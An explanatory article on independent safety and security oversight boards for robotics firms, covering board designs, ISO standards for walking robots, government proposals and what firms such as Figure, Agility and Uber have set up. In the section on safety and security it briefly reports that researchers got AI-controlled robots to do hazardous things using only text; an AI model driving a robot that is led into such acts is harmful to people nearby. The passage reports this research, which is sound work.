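# Safety and security oversight boards for robotics firms

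## What an oversight board is, and what is particular about robots

An oversight board is a standing group of people who review a company's decisions on safety, security or ethics and who do not report to the managers making those decisions. Meta has one for the content on Facebook and Instagram, and Axon, which makes Tasers, had one until nine of its eleven members resigned in 2022, as Schuett, Reuel and Carlier describe in their 2023 preprint, *How to design an AI ethics board*. Robotics firms make or operate machines that sense, decide and act physically, including humanoids, drones and driverless vehicles. Few of these firms have a documented board. Yet a growing share of their machines runs on physical AI (also called embodied AI), meaning AI models that control a machine's movements.

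An oversight board is meant to address an ordinary conflict of interest. The people who decide whether a robot is ready for customers are often also responsible for meeting the launch date. The company's directors could overrule them, but many directors work part-time and depend on what management tells them, so Schuett and colleagues think directors need an independent ally.

### Neighbouring bodies

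A safety department does much of the same reading and testing as an oversight board, but its staff are employees. If they object to a launch, they are opposing senior managers who can overrule or dismiss them.

A certifier is an outside company, usually paid by the manufacturer, that tests a product against a published standard. In February 2026 the testing company SGS confirmed that a series of Dobot's robot arms met the cybersecurity requirements of the standard for industrial robots. SGS says that its laboratory in Guangzhou examined access control, communication protocols and software updates, among other things, and that its staff helped Dobot refine the design. SGS's job did not include judging whether Dobot should sell the arms to a particular customer.

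Standards committees write the requirements. The main one for robots is TC 299, a technical committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). Many of its experts come from the industry. The trade magazine Tech Briefs names people from the robot makers Boston Dynamics and Agility Robotics among the leaders of the American delegation on walking robots. The Information, a technology news site, reports that roboticists are divided over how strict the rules should be. A standards committee writes for a whole industry and does not decide whether a particular firm can launch a product.

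A regulator has statutory power over individual firms. It can fine a company or order a product off the market without the company's consent. An oversight board has only the powers that the firm or an agreement with a government gives it, but it may learn of a decision while the firm can still change it.

### Four forms

An advisory board is an oversight board whose conclusions the firm may ignore. The firm usually picks outside experts and asks for their opinion. They can publish their objections or resign, and either may embarrass the firm, but the firm can still go ahead with the product.

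A board committee has more power. It is made up of some of the company's directors and has whatever legal powers the full board gives it, and the full board can replace senior executives. Its weaknesses are that directors owe their duties to the company and aren't required to know much about robots.

Governments sometimes impose a board for security reasons, for instance because foreign investors could otherwise get access to a firm's code or data. Managers cannot dissolve such a board at will. But because its job is security, it may have no member responsible for preventing injuries to workers, such as crushed hands.

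Unlike the others, the industry-review body stands outside the firm. It investigates or supervises many firms in one industry, as the National Transportation Safety Board does with transport accidents in the United States. Strictly speaking, it is not an oversight board, because it belongs to no firm, and where it can issue binding orders it is hard to distinguish from a regulator. The comparison includes it because it reviews the same kinds of failure, outside any manager's control.

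### The choices in designing a board

Schuett and colleagues define an "ethics board" broadly as a collective body intended to promote an organization's ethical behaviour, so a committee of employees would qualify. They group the design choices into five categories: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its membership, how it makes decisions and whether they bind the company, and its resources. They had AI developers such as OpenAI and DeepMind in mind, and say only that hardware companies might also benefit from the analysis. The later sections cover these five choices for robotics firms.

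Schuett and colleagues discuss six possible responsibilities for a board: advising the directors, overseeing releases, supporting risk assessments, reviewing the company's risk management as a whole, interpreting its ethics principles, and serving as a contact point for whistleblowers. Most of these apply to robots with little change. For example, they support the whistleblower role with the case of an engineer who finds a severe safety flaw but whose superior wants to release anyway, and the same could happen with a flaw in a humanoid's knee. They also warn that adding a board may lead other teams to assess risks less thoroughly because they count on the board to do it, which is worst when the board can only do a sanity check. This danger is probably greater with robots, since a proper check requires machines and test hours as well as documents.

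A board's mandate sets out its responsibilities in writing, including which matters it reviews and when, for example before a new robot ships or before every software update. The most important resource here is an information right, an enforceable claim to access documents, data and staff without management's permission. Without this right, even a board with a wide mandate reviews only what managers choose to show it.

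### What changes when the AI moves a machine

Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, put the number of industrial robots in use at around 5 million, most of them an older type that repeats a single task. An engineer can map in advance where such a robot's arm will move and put a cage around it. Barez (2026), an AI safety researcher at Oxford, argues in the opinion piece *AI robots can go rogue* that this method stops working once a robot takes an order to clean up a spill, interprets the room and makes up a plan on the spot.

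A robot's mistake can injure someone immediately, whereas a chatbot's mistake usually harms no one until a person acts on it. Barez gives the example of a kettle. The tilt and the flow of water are the same whether the water lands in a mug or on a child's hand, so a list of forbidden movements would not help much. Rachman and colleagues calculate that a robot that acts as intended 99% of the time and makes 10,000 movements a day makes 100 mistakes a day. Many of these will be harmless, but some will be near misses, events that could have injured someone but did not. A board that hears only about injuries will learn of problems late.

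Those hundred mistakes come from one robot. Robots of the same model commonly run copies of the same software, and one update can change the behaviour of all of them within hours. If a firm has 1,000 such robots in service and an update lowers their reliability from 99.9% to 99%, the fleet goes from 10,000 mistakes a day to 100,000. Fleets are also growing. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of around 82,000 humanoids shipped in 2026, against approximately 2,500 in 2024. A certificate issued before an update gives limited assurance, because the laboratory tested the robot with its earlier software. Schuett and colleagues describe a practice called staged release, in which a developer publishes a smaller AI model first and larger ones only if no meaningful misuse appears. The nearest equivalent for robots would be to update a few machines and watch them for some weeks before updating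 the rest. A board that reviews a robot only once, at launch, has no say in later updates, how they are rolled out, or how large the fleet becomes.

The customer also shapes what the robot does. A maker may expect its robot to handle boxes in a warehouse, but the buyer decides where it works and around whom, and also chooses the task if the robot takes spoken orders. Barez contrasts this with driverless cars, which operate with traffic laws, signals and mapped roads that have no equivalent in a kitchen or a hospital room. He adds that existing liability law has not yet been applied to such cases, so the blame for an injury might fall on the user who gave the order, the firm that built the body or the firm that trained the model. An oversight board belongs to only one of these firms and may know little about the others.

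Finally, a walking robot may fall when its power is cut. Cutting the power is the obvious way to make most machines safe, and a robot arm on a fixed base stays where it is. But a two-legged robot needs constant control to keep its balance, and without power it can fall on someone standing beside it. Agility Robotics has partly solved this in its humanoid Digit, which keeps power to the motors while it slows down and then removes it, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in Line-Side Operations*. This helps when someone orders a stop, but not when the battery fails. Barez wants robots to have a physical emergency brake that works even when the AI is wrong. That is sensible, but on a two-legged robot the brake must not itself cause a fall. Keeping the robot away from people is not an easy solution either, since the whole value of a humanoid lies in touching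 things, according to an expert quoted by Tech Briefs.

### Safety and security

Suppose a humanoid robot carrying crates in a warehouse walks into a crouching worker because its vision model mistook her for empty floor. That is a failure of safety, which means freedom from harm caused by accident, malfunction or a wrong decision by the machine. If an intruder had taken over the controls and steered the robot into her, the collision would be a failure of security, which means protection against people who would take over, misuse or spy through the machine.

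The worker's injury is the same in both cases, but the response differs. After the malfunction, engineers look for a fault that will recur until they remove it. Closing the way in that an intruder used is not enough, because the intruder will look for another. Other firms should hear about the malfunction quickly, whereas security staff may have good reason to keep a weakness secret until they have fixed it. An intruder who only wants the robot's camera images may also leave no sign of the intrusion.

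A single case can involve both safety and security. Barez and his colleagues got a range of AI-controlled robots to do hazardous things using only text, without hacking any hardware. This was a security problem because someone deliberately misused the robots, but it was also a safety problem because the AI model's judgement failed. A board whose mandate covers only one of the two could reasonably think the case was someone else's responsibility. Research also focuses more on safety. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies published between 2021 and 2025 and found that most dealt with physical safety and fewer with cybersecurity or standards.

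### Where the standards stand

For industrial arms, a board can use established standards. ISO (2025) published the current edition of the main one, ISO 10218-1, in February 2025. It covers industrial robots but not service robots or consumer products, and now includes the cybersecurity requirements that SGS tested Dobot's arms against. A companion standard, ISO 13849-1, covers the safety-related parts of control systems. Mantis Robotics (2026) announced that an SGS subsidiary had certified Mantis's arm, which works without a fence, to both standards. The US version of ISO 10218, R15.06, is voluntary, as Mehta notes in *Updated Standard for Industrial Robots Covers Safety, Offers Clarification* (2025).

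A robot that walks round a factory fits none of the older standards, according to the proposal for a new one that ISO put out for comment. ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that travels. ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks but excludes machines that balance themselves. ISO 13482, the standard for service robots, does not address industrial workplaces. A separate ISO working draft for other industrial mobile robots also excludes self-balancing ones.

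ISO is developing a new standard, ISO 25785-1, to fill this gap. It covers industrial mobile robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, however many legs or wheels they have. The drafters chose balance as the criterion because the industry finds it hard to agree on what a humanoid is, according to Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3. By her February 2026 account in ZDNet Korea's *휴머노이드 안전기준 만든다"…ISO 국제표준 논의 본격화*, the project was approved in May 2025 and involves more than 120 experts from 17 countries. She expects publication around May 2028, which she calls quick for a standard.

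By June 2026 ISO had sent the text to the committee's members for consultation as a committee draft. It must still pass two votes, first as a draft international standard and then as a final draft, and each requires approval from at least 75% of the national members voting (ISO, 2026). The standard will apply only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it will not cover homes. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction an operator controls entirely. Integrating the robots it covers into a particular workplace, which involves the customer's choices, is left to a later Part 2.

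ISO is revising ISO 13482, its 2014 standard for robots in homes and other service settings. The new text was a final draft in the approval phase in June 2026, according to ISO. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher in South Korea, criticises it for covering hazard identification and risk assessment without setting limits or proposing test methods. Another international standard, published in 2026 for legged service robots, does include tests on stairs, slopes and obstacles. These tests measure how well a robot moves and performs its tasks, according to the Russian news report *Первый в мире стандарт для шагающих роботов* (2026), and a robot that climbs stairs well may still be dangerous to a person below it.

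A firm that wants to put walking robots among warehouse workers before 2028 therefore has no finished standard written for such robots. It can write a safety case, which is a documented argument, with evidence, that the system is safe enough for a stated use. Somebody then has to judge whether that level of safety is acceptable, and a certifier has little to measure it against without a standard. Making that judgment is perhaps the clearest role for an oversight board in a robotics firm, though it is more demanding than checking a certificate.

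Publication will not oblige anyone to comply, either. According to ZDNet Korea, Franklin says that standards are not law but that firms have to follow them once customers or regulators ask for certification. China may go further. In August 2026 its industry ministry proposed creating at least 100 key standards for humanoids by 2028, including some on safety governance and ethics, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). Late that year the ministry announced a consultation on a mandatory ethics standard. The draft would give every humanoid a tamper-proof identification number, require encrypted storage of biometric data, and set out the responsibilities of developers, manufacturers and operators, according to 24 Chasa's *Китай предлага задължителен етичен стандарт за хуманоидните роботи*.

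## What has been proposed for robotics

Since 2014, academics and legislators have proposed several bodies to deal specifically with robots. Most would advise governments and have little or no access to what happens inside a firm. Two proposals would bear more directly on a firm's own decisions. A European plan would have ethics committees review robot tests, and a California county's plan would require permits for humanoids.

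### A federal robotics commission

In *The Case for a Federal Robotics Commission* (2014), Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, proposed a small federal agency to advise the rest of the US government on robots. He begins with Toyota, whose customers alleged that their cars had accelerated unexpectedly, causing deaths and injuries. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) found mechanical problems, such as floor mats that could trap the accelerator pedal, but some experts suspected the software. Congress ordered a search for electronic causes. NHTSA lacked the expertise to do this, so it turned to NASA, whose engineers cleared Toyota's electronics in February 2011. Calo thinks NHTSA cannot keep relying on NASA, because driverless cars will run far more complex software than a 2010 sedan and NASA has other work to do.

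Calo gives several more examples of officials who struggled with robots. Nevada passed the first driverless-car law in 2011, but its definition was so broad that it would have put heavy obligations on ordinary cars with automatic crash avoidance, and the state had to repeal and replace it. The Federal Aviation Administration at first avoided the privacy problems of drones because its expertise was in safety. The Food and Drug Administration may have moved too fast on surgical robots. Some critics think it approved them by comparing them to keyhole surgery, but when a robot glitches, the surgeons must continue by hand while the patient stays under anaesthetic for longer. All of these bodies already had legal powers, but in Calo's view they lacked knowledge of robots and had no regular way to share what they did learn.

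Calo's commission would start with a handful of engineers and computer scientists working with experts in law and policy. It would fund basic research, advise federal agencies and lawmakers at every level, and bring companies, academics and campaigners together. It could also file briefs in court cases that depend on how software and hardware interact. Calo gives it no power to demand documents from a manufacturer or stop a product, so it would learn about a particular robot mainly from agencies that asked for its advice or from what the manufacturer chose to share. He opposes general enforcement while the technology is so young, but he wants the commission to be the core of an agency that could regulate robots later.

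Congress does not appear to have taken up Calo's idea for a commission. *Bills introduced to strengthen U.S. robotics competitiveness, humanoid security* (Demaitre, 2026) reports that Brendan Schulman, head of policy at the robot maker Boston Dynamics, called a February 2026 bill the first federal legislation in support of the American robotics industry. This is indirect evidence, because Schulman was talking about support for the industry, and Calo's commission would also have advised on its dangers.

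### The European Parliament's agency

Three years after Calo, the European Parliament's resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (February 2017) asked the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, to consider designating a similar body, a European Agency for Robotics and Artificial Intelligence. The agency would supply technical, ethical and regulatory expertise to public authorities in the EU and its member states. Its staff would include regulators and outside experts, who would monitor uses of robots across industries, identify good standards and recommend new rules where needed. It might also run a register of advanced robots, although the Parliament left open which robots would need registering. The agency could learn from the register which robots were on the market, but not how a firm had decided that they were safe.

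The Parliament went further than Calo on access to information. The annex to the resolution calls for access to a robot's source code, input data and construction details when someone needs them to investigate an accident, or to keep robots reliable, safe and secure. The resolution also recommends a "black box" that records what an advanced robot does and the logic behind its decisions. Both would help anyone reviewing a near miss. But the annex does not specify who would have the right of access, so it is unclear whether the agency could have used it, let alone a board inside the firm.

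The annex also proposes a code for research ethics committees, which review research involving human participants at universities and other institutions. These committees resemble an oversight board more closely than the agency does. Under the code, a committee reviewing robotics research would be independent of the research and free of conflicts of interest with the organisation's governance structures. Its members would bring scientific, legal and ethical knowledge, and some would be lay people. Under a separate model licence, designers should obtain a positive opinion from such a committee before they test a robot in a real environment or involve people in its development. After approval, the committee should ask for a full account of the research if a monitoring report raised significant concerns. If researchers were acting unethically, it should consider withdrawing its approval, and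 the research should stop.

A robotics firm that followed this code would have a group with a written mandate, a fixed point at which it reviews a project, and some power over what happens next. But the code would leave large gaps. It covers only research, so a committee could approve a test in a care home and then have no say when the firm sells a thousand of the same robots. A software update to robots already in service might also fall outside the code, unless the firm treated the update as research. And a firm could decline to have a committee at all, because the Parliament offered the licence only as a model, to go with a voluntary code of conduct for engineers.

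The Commission did not have to follow the Parliament's request, but it had to give reasons if it refused, according to EU Reporter's *Robots and artificial intelligence MEPs call for EU wide liability rules* (2017). Carlos Moedas, the commissioner for research, had partly answered the request in the debate the day before the vote. Kalogeraki's *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017) reports that he told members that EU laws on machinery, product safety and data protection already applied to robots, and that the Commission was looking into whether they needed adjusting. In her account, he did not mention the agency.

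The Commission published a fuller response in May 2017. The initiatives the National Law Review describes concern product liability and safety, certification and insurance for driverless cars, and research funding. Two years later, according to *Artificial Intelligence Governance and Ethics* (2019), the Commission had still not released the kind of proposal requested, apparently the new law on robots that the Parliament wanted. The agency seems to have got no further than the resolution.

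### Two American commissions on competitiveness

The bill that Schulman welcomed would create a robotics commission, but for a different purpose from Calo's. Jay Obernolte, Jennifer McClellan and Bob Latta introduced the *National Commission on Robotics Act* (H.R. 7334) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 3 February 2026. The Commerce Department would set up a "Commission on American Leadership in Robotics" with 18 members. The leaders of the two parties in each chamber of Congress would appoint three members each, and the president would appoint the other six. Any post still empty 45 days after the commission's creation would be eliminated.

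The bill's list of topics covers American competitiveness, ways to keep a technological lead, foreign developments, investment, recruitment and supply chains, but not injuries or product safety. The commission could still study safety, because it could add any matter it considered appropriate. But its members would need expertise only in robotics or its applications, and the bill reserves no seat for a specialist in accidents or a representative of the people who work beside robots.

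The commission could request any information it considered necessary from any federal department or agency, and the head of that agency would have to provide it. The bill contains no equivalent duty for companies. For example, the commission could ask the Labor Department for its records on how often a humanoid had fallen near a worker, but the manufacturer could refuse to answer the same question. The commission also could not order a firm to do anything. It would send Congress and the president an interim report within a year and a final report within two, and close 18 months after the final report. FedScoop's *House lawmakers lay groundwork to create robotics commission* describes the commission as a way to start research and inform later legislation, with no long-term role.

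The commission proposed in H.R. 7334 would not oversee any firm, but some of its rules would suit a body that did. The person who appointed a member could remove that member only for cause, after giving notice, and with the agreement of three quarters of the serving members. A robotics firm could adopt the same rule to stop its chief executive from dismissing a critic from an oversight board. The rule on gifts is a poorer model. The commission could accept goods and services, but not money, from outside the government, and would have to document them and avoid conflicts of interest. A robot maker could presumably lend it a machine to study. A board that had to judge that company's machines would need stricter conditions for such a loan.

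The House sent the bill to four committees. On 9 June 2026 four senators, two from each party, introduced a version in the Senate (Office of Senator Todd Young, *Young, Colleagues Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Establish National Commission on Robotics*, 2026). A separate Senate bill addresses security and would bar federal agencies from buying humanoid robots from China and some other countries, but it also creates no board.

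While Congress considered the bill, the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), a private non-profit that makes recommendations on American competitiveness, set up its own commission. It announced the National Security Commission on Robotics for Advanced Manufacturing in March 2026 (SCSP, 2026). SCSP's president, Ylli Bajraktari, chairs the commission with two senators, the Republican Ted Budd and the Democrat Elissa Slotkin.

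Of the 14 other commissioners, ten work for companies or investment firms. They include Schulman of Boston Dynamics, the chief executive of FANUC America, which makes industrial arms, the chief revenue officer of Path Robotics, and the founder of Mytra. The other four come from universities and a university research laboratory. This is a sensible group to ask about factories and investment, but not about whether Boston Dynamics should delay a product, since one member works for the company and others may compete with it or sell to it.

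SCSP has given the commission four areas of work: a national framework for investment, the training of technicians and engineers, targets for the use of robots, and policies and capital for the industry. None of them covers accidents or the review of a firm's decisions, though Slotkin did mention protecting workers. The commission is a private group, so it has no legal power to obtain a company's documents. It plans to publish its final report in March 2027, and would affect a robotics firm only if a government or company chose to follow its advice.

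### Permits in San Mateo County

San Mateo County, south of San Francisco, is considering regulating companies directly. In the summer of 2026 its elected Board of Supervisors told staff to draft an ordinance on the commercial use of humanoid robots. Companies would have to pay for a permit before bringing such a robot into a workplace, and the county could be the first to require this, according to KQED's *San Mateo County Could Be First to Regulate Humanoid Robots*. The supervisors have adopted only a resolution, so no permit will be required until they pass the ordinance.

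Ray Mueller, the supervisor who wrote the resolution, wants the permits mainly so that the county can track where humanoids are at work and assess risks such as fires and lost jobs. The fees would help pay for responding to lithium-ion battery fires, which a spokesman for the firefighters' union said burn hotter than ordinary fires and release more toxins. A representative of the local labour council asked who is accountable when something goes wrong. Mueller told the supervisors that he did not intend to prohibit the technology or even to put guardrails on it.

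A permit could be a strong tool because a company needs one before it can go ahead. The county could ask each applicant for a safety case, require permit holders to report every fall and near miss, and refuse or withdraw permits. As Mueller describes the plan, however, the county intends to count the robots and charge for them. The ordinance would determine whether the county could do more and who would apply. If the business that uses the robot holds the permit, the county may learn very little about the manufacturer's testing, even if it learns a great deal about one warehouse.

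Ken Goldberg, a robotics professor at Berkeley, told KQED that it was not a bad idea to start thinking about legislation, but that humanoids capable of practical work were at least ten years away. He said they walk well and do backflips but have poor motor skills, partly because the largest dataset for training them holds about one year of data, compared with 100,000 years for language models. His estimate is a reason to doubt that San Mateo will soon have many robots to count, but a weaker reason to delay safety rules. A clumsy robot may well be more dangerous to people nearby than a skilful one, and companies are already trying humanoids out. In San Francisco, Tau Robotics rents out humanoids to clean homes and offices for 30 dollars an hour, supervised by remote human operators.

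Other researchers have asked for changes to robots or standards, such as Barez's emergency brake and the test methods that Lee found missing for home robots. These measures would give a board something definite to check, but somebody would still have to decide whether a particular robot had passed and what to do if it had not.

### Whether robots need a body of their own

Calo argues for a separate body mainly because very different robots raise similar problems, so a single group of experts could help many agencies. He names three features that robots share. They can physically hurt people. They sometimes do useful things that their operators did not foresee, which makes blame hard to assign because the law relies heavily on intention and foreseeability. People also respond to them as if somebody were there, and soldiers have reportedly even risked their lives to save a military robot. An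 agency that meets these problems only occasionally will learn slowly and may copy rules from the most similar product it already knows.

The science fiction writer Cory Doctorow objected that he could not think of a legal principle that would apply to robots and not be equally useful for computers. Calo answers with examples from American law. If a word processor freezes and destroys a document, the user generally cannot sue the software company, in part because the economic loss doctrine limits claims for purely financial harm. The doctrine does not protect the company if a glitch injures someone. A federal law also shields Facebook from liability for much of what its users post, but it would probably not stop someone hurt by a drone app from suing the store that sold it.

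This is a good answer to Doctorow, but a weaker argument for the proposed commission. Governments have long regulated machines that can injure people, and Moedas's list shows how many European laws already cover robots. Some of Calo's examples also fit his answer poorly. He wants the commission to advise on trading algorithms, which have no body, and on radios that choose their own frequency. If a separate commission is needed because robots can injure people, it has no obvious reason to advise on stock trading. If it is needed because software behaves unpredictably, it would have to cover a large part of AI and would no longer be specific to robots.

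The strongest argument against relying on existing regulators is that each covers one kind of product or place, while the same humanoid may count as industrial machinery in one setting and a household appliance in another. Walking factory robots, for example, fit none of ISO's older standards. However, an existing ISO committee is closing that gap, and a general law on machinery or product safety can apply to a robot for which no specific standard exists. The case of walking robots is therefore a reason for more expertise and better coordination, but it does not settle whether these require a new agency.

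Existing bodies could perhaps provide both. Robohub's *When it comes to regulating robotics, multiple questions are at issue* (2014) criticized Calo for leaving out the National Robotics Initiative, two congressional caucuses and the White House science office's coordination work. Calo discusses the science office, where a roboticist had worked for a time, and concedes that it or the federal standards institute could hold the necessary knowledge. But he argues that scattering experts across agencies will make less sense as robots become more important, and that a body used to advising Congress or writing standards would be an awkward choice to advise everyone.

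The awkwardness of borrowing engineers from another agency is a weak reason to found a new one. Calo's opening example, the Toyota case, may even be evidence against doing so. NHTSA had the power to investigate and NASA had the engineers, and together they produced an answer. A permanent agreement to lend engineers might achieve much of what Calo wants at a lower cost, provided that the lending agency could spare them. This is less certain now that many more robots are in use than in 2011.

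Another objection is that an advisory commission would not stay advisory. Reason's *Do We Really Need a Federal Robotics Commission?* predicts that the commissioners would seek larger budgets and more power, and would do to robots what the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has done to nuclear power. Heney (2017), in *European Parliament's motion on robotics regulation may bolster bureaucracy*, raised a similar worry about the European plan. Reason's piece is short and offers little evidence beyond the comparison. But Calo can hardly dismiss the prediction, because he hopes the commission could one day become a regulator.

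Calo answers the fear that regulation will hold the industry back by noting that Google lobbied Nevada to regulate driverless cars, presumably because it wanted to be sure that its cars were legal. He also admits that agencies can come under the influence of the companies they regulate. In robotics, this risk may be greater than the risk of an agency having too much power. Calo's commission would promote robotics as well as advise on its dangers, and the commission in H.R. 7334 would study only how to help the industry grow.

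## What robotics firms have in place

The American and European proposals described so far would let each robotics firm decide whether to have an oversight board. A firm that has one can also decide what to publish about it. Outsiders mostly have to piece the facts together from testimony, product launches and social media posts.

### Eight firms

The table covers eight developers of humanoids and other mobile robots. "None found" means that a search found nothing. "Not searched" means that no search was done, so the firm may well have a board that the table doesn't list.

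| Firm | Oversight board | Charter and members published | What stands in its place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston Dynamics | Not searched; its 2026 testimony to Congress mentions none | Not searched | A white paper on security; the 2022 pledge |
| Agility Robotics | Not searched | Not searched | Nvidia's Halos programme; the 2022 pledge |
| Figure AI | None found | None found | A safety center staffed by the firm |
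| 1X | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Tesla | Not searched | Not searched | Not searched |
| Google DeepMind | Outside board not searched | Not searched | An internal review council |
| Unitree | Not searched | Not searched | A seat on a government standards committee; the 2022 pledge |
| UBTech | Unclear | Unclear | An adults-only rule for its companion robots |

The table has too many open entries to show that robot makers generally lack boards. Even "none found" is weak evidence, because a private company generally doesn't have to disclose its board committees and can consult outside experts in confidence. Stock market listings may make the search easier, since listed companies usually have to disclose more about their directors. A board committee on safety should therefore be easier to find in their filings than an informal panel of advisers. Unitree went public in Shanghai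 in August 2026, and Agility plans to go public this year through a merger, according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People* (2026).

A secret board also has less influence than a public one, because nobody outside the firm would notice if its members resigned. By contrast, most of Axon's board resigned publicly in 2022.

Some recent evidence about Boston Dynamics comes from its chief legal officer, Jason Fiorillo, who testified before a House subcommittee in June 2026. *Testimony of Jason Fiorillo* (Fiorillo, 2026) cites a white paper on how the company secures its robots, and the testimony does not mention an oversight board. But he was asking Congress for a national robotics strategy, so he had little reason to describe how the company reviews its own launches. He also asked for a federal framework that would override state rules on safety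 standards, testing and commercial deployment. Such a law might block local permits like the ones San Mateo County is considering. If the replacement federal rules were weak, robot makers would face less outside oversight, and internal review would matter more.

When Google DeepMind launched its Gemini Robotics models in March 2025, it said it worked with an internal review group called the Responsibility and Safety Council. Such a group may be better informed than any outside board, but its members are employees. Whether it counts as an oversight board depends on whether they answer to the managers whose projects they review.

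Tesla develops humanoids and also uses other companies' robots in its factories. Robotics and Automation News reports that a robot arm injured a technician at its Fremont plant in July 2023. Someone had moved the arm from its usual place on the production line, and it started unexpectedly while he was working on it. He is suing Tesla and Fanuc, which made the arm. A board that reviewed only Tesla's humanoid would have had no reason to examine this accident.

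### Figure's safety center

Figure AI announced its Center for the Advancement of Humanoid Safety in January 2025. Its head was Rob Gruendel, the company's chief safety engineer, who had worked on safety at Amazon Robotics, according to Digital Watch's *Figure AI tackles workplace safety for robots*. The center planned to test whether Figure's robots stay stable when standing and moving, recognise people and animals, and can move out of the way to avoid injuring someone. It also planned to develop safety standards and invite suggestions from customers and the public, according to heise online's *Figure AI establishes center for the safety of humanoid robots*.

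Gruendel wanted certification to depend on where a robot works. He argued that passing a test written for laboratory or office equipment was not enough for a device that detects people if the robot would be used outdoors or in a harsh factory. An oversight board could apply the same reasoning to any certificate that managers show it by asking whether the test conditions resemble the customer's site.

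The most unusual part of the plan was a promise to publish quarterly reports that would include a list of failures. The list could have given outsiders a record of near misses if Figure had included falls and wrong movements that hurt nobody. No such report has been found. Gruendel has since sued Figure, and the case is relevant to the question of what a board can see.

The center was closer to a safety department than to an oversight board. Its head worked for Figure, and heise online mentions no outside members and no power to delay a launch.

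The plan also focused on factories and other workplaces, while Figure designed its next model, Figure 03, for homes as well. Figure says the new robot's soft materials and improved battery make it safer in homes. Soft materials may help if the robot bumps into a child, but they wouldn't protect the child from scalding if the robot poured boiling water on them.

### Nvidia's inspection lab

Nvidia sells the chips and software that many robots run on. In June 2026 it announced Halos for Robotics, a set of hardware, software and services for building and testing safe robots. One part uses external cameras to extend what a robot can perceive, which could help it notice a worker hidden behind a shelf. The part closest to oversight is the AI Systems Inspection Lab, which helps robot makers adopt Halos and prepare for certification by outside companies such as TÜV Rheinland, UL Solutions and SGS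 (Dotson, 2026, *Nvidia introduces Halos for Robotics to bridge the physical AI safety gap*).

Engineers at such a lab can compare designs from several companies, so they may well find faults that the robot maker missed. But Nvidia benefits when more robot makers build on its products, so it has a commercial interest in seeing them succeed. Like a certifier, the lab also lets the maker decide whether to remove the barriers around a robot.

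Agility, the first company to use Halos for its robots, faces that decision. Earlier models of its humanoid Digit had to work behind physical barriers. In September 2026 Agility unveiled the Digit 5, which it designed to work near people without barriers. The robot uses sensors and AI to detect people, and stops or sits down if necessary to avoid a collision. Lights and sounds warn people nearby when it is about to move. These descriptions come from the company. Claims Journal adds that humanoids with legs are less predictable and riskier near people than similar machines on wheels.

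Agility has strong commercial reasons to remove the barriers. It had about $1.8 million in revenue in 2025 and an operating loss of $140 million, and it reports about $300 million in orders spread over several years. Its chief business officer, Daniel Diez, said a customer cannot put 150 robots in a warehouse if each needs its own plexiglass walls. He is probably right, and the new robot may be safe enough to work without barriers, but managers who need the sales are badly placed to judge its safety alone.

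An oversight board could start with the company's figure of more than 65,000 hours of operation. The earlier models worked behind barriers, so most of these hours are probably poor evidence of how a Digit behaves when someone walks past it. The board could ask how many of the hours were spent with people nearby and how many near misses occurred in them, since inspecting the robot's design would not supply either figure.

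### The pledge not to arm robots

In October 2022 Boston Dynamics, Agility, Unitree and three other companies published an open letter promising not to weaponise their general-purpose mobile robots or the software that runs them, and not to help others do so. They also promised to review customers' intended uses where possible. They did not object to technologies that governments already used to defend themselves and enforce the law.

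Because the pledge is public, employees and customers can cite it if a signatory starts selling armed robots. It is of little use against accidents, such as a robot crushing a worker's hand, because it covers only weapons. The letter also did not set up a body to hear complaints or decide whether a company had broken the pledge.

A maker may lose control of a robot after selling it. Fiorillo cites a four-legged robot with a flamethrower, sold by a company called Throwflame, and says the underlying machine is obviously Unitree's. He works for a competitor and does not say whether Unitree knew about the flamethrower. If it did not, the case shows that a promise about the maker's own conduct achieves little without checks on resellers. If it did, somebody would have to judge whether Unitree had broken its pledge.

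Some uses are harder to classify. According to Fiorillo, military agencies use Boston Dynamics' robots to investigate improvised bombs and guard sensitive places. Neither use requires arming the robot, but a guard robot could help armed soldiers find a target. Under the pledge, each company interprets its own promise. An oversight board could instead decide such cases before a sale and explain its reasons.

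### Uber's advisory board

Uber set up an outside board for its driverless cars in 2019 and published its members and general mandate. After one of its test cars struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018, Uber hired the law firm LeClairRyan to examine the safety culture of its self-driving division, the Advanced Technologies Group. The firm recommended an independent outside board, among other changes, and Uber announced one about a year after the firm's report, according to VentureBeat's *Uber announces independent self-driving safety and responsibility board* (2019).

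The Self-Driving Safety and Responsibility Advisory Board had six members:

- George Snyder, the chair, was president of an aviation safety firm.
- Jeffrey Runge, the vice-chair, was a former head of NHTSA.
- David Carbaugh, the secretary, was a former Boeing test pilot who had worked on flight safety.
- Shailen Bhatt was president of the Intelligent Transportation Society of America.
- Adrian Lund was a former president of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety.
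- Victoria Nneji taught robotics and mechanical engineering at Duke University.

Gardner Business Media's *Uber Forms Robo-Taxi Board* points out that the choice of Snyder fitted LeClairRyan's advice that Uber copy aviation's safety practices, including a way for employees to report concerns. Several members had long experience of preventing crashes, so the group was much better suited to judging a safety case than the robotics commissions proposed by Congress and SCSP. But only Nneji had a background in robotics, and the published descriptions mention no cybersecurity specialist.

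Uber asked the board to review its self-driving division's policies and suggest changes. The members would comment on the division's goals and on how it developed the technology and brought it to market. They would also identify risks, recommend what to do about them, and look for ways to improve public understanding of driverless cars. The last task fits poorly with the others, because a board that helps explain a product to the public may find it harder to criticise it.

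The board's members served two-year terms and met every quarter. A board that meets quarterly can review a policy on how long test drivers may work, but it can't approve each software update or road test. The published mandate did not allow the board to stop a test, so its role was advisory.

It is less clear what the members could see. In a letter to a House subcommittee, Uber (2020) wrote that it had given federal crash investigators complete access to information about its technology. Uber described the board as independent and listed it among the changes since the crash, but did not mention giving the members similar access.

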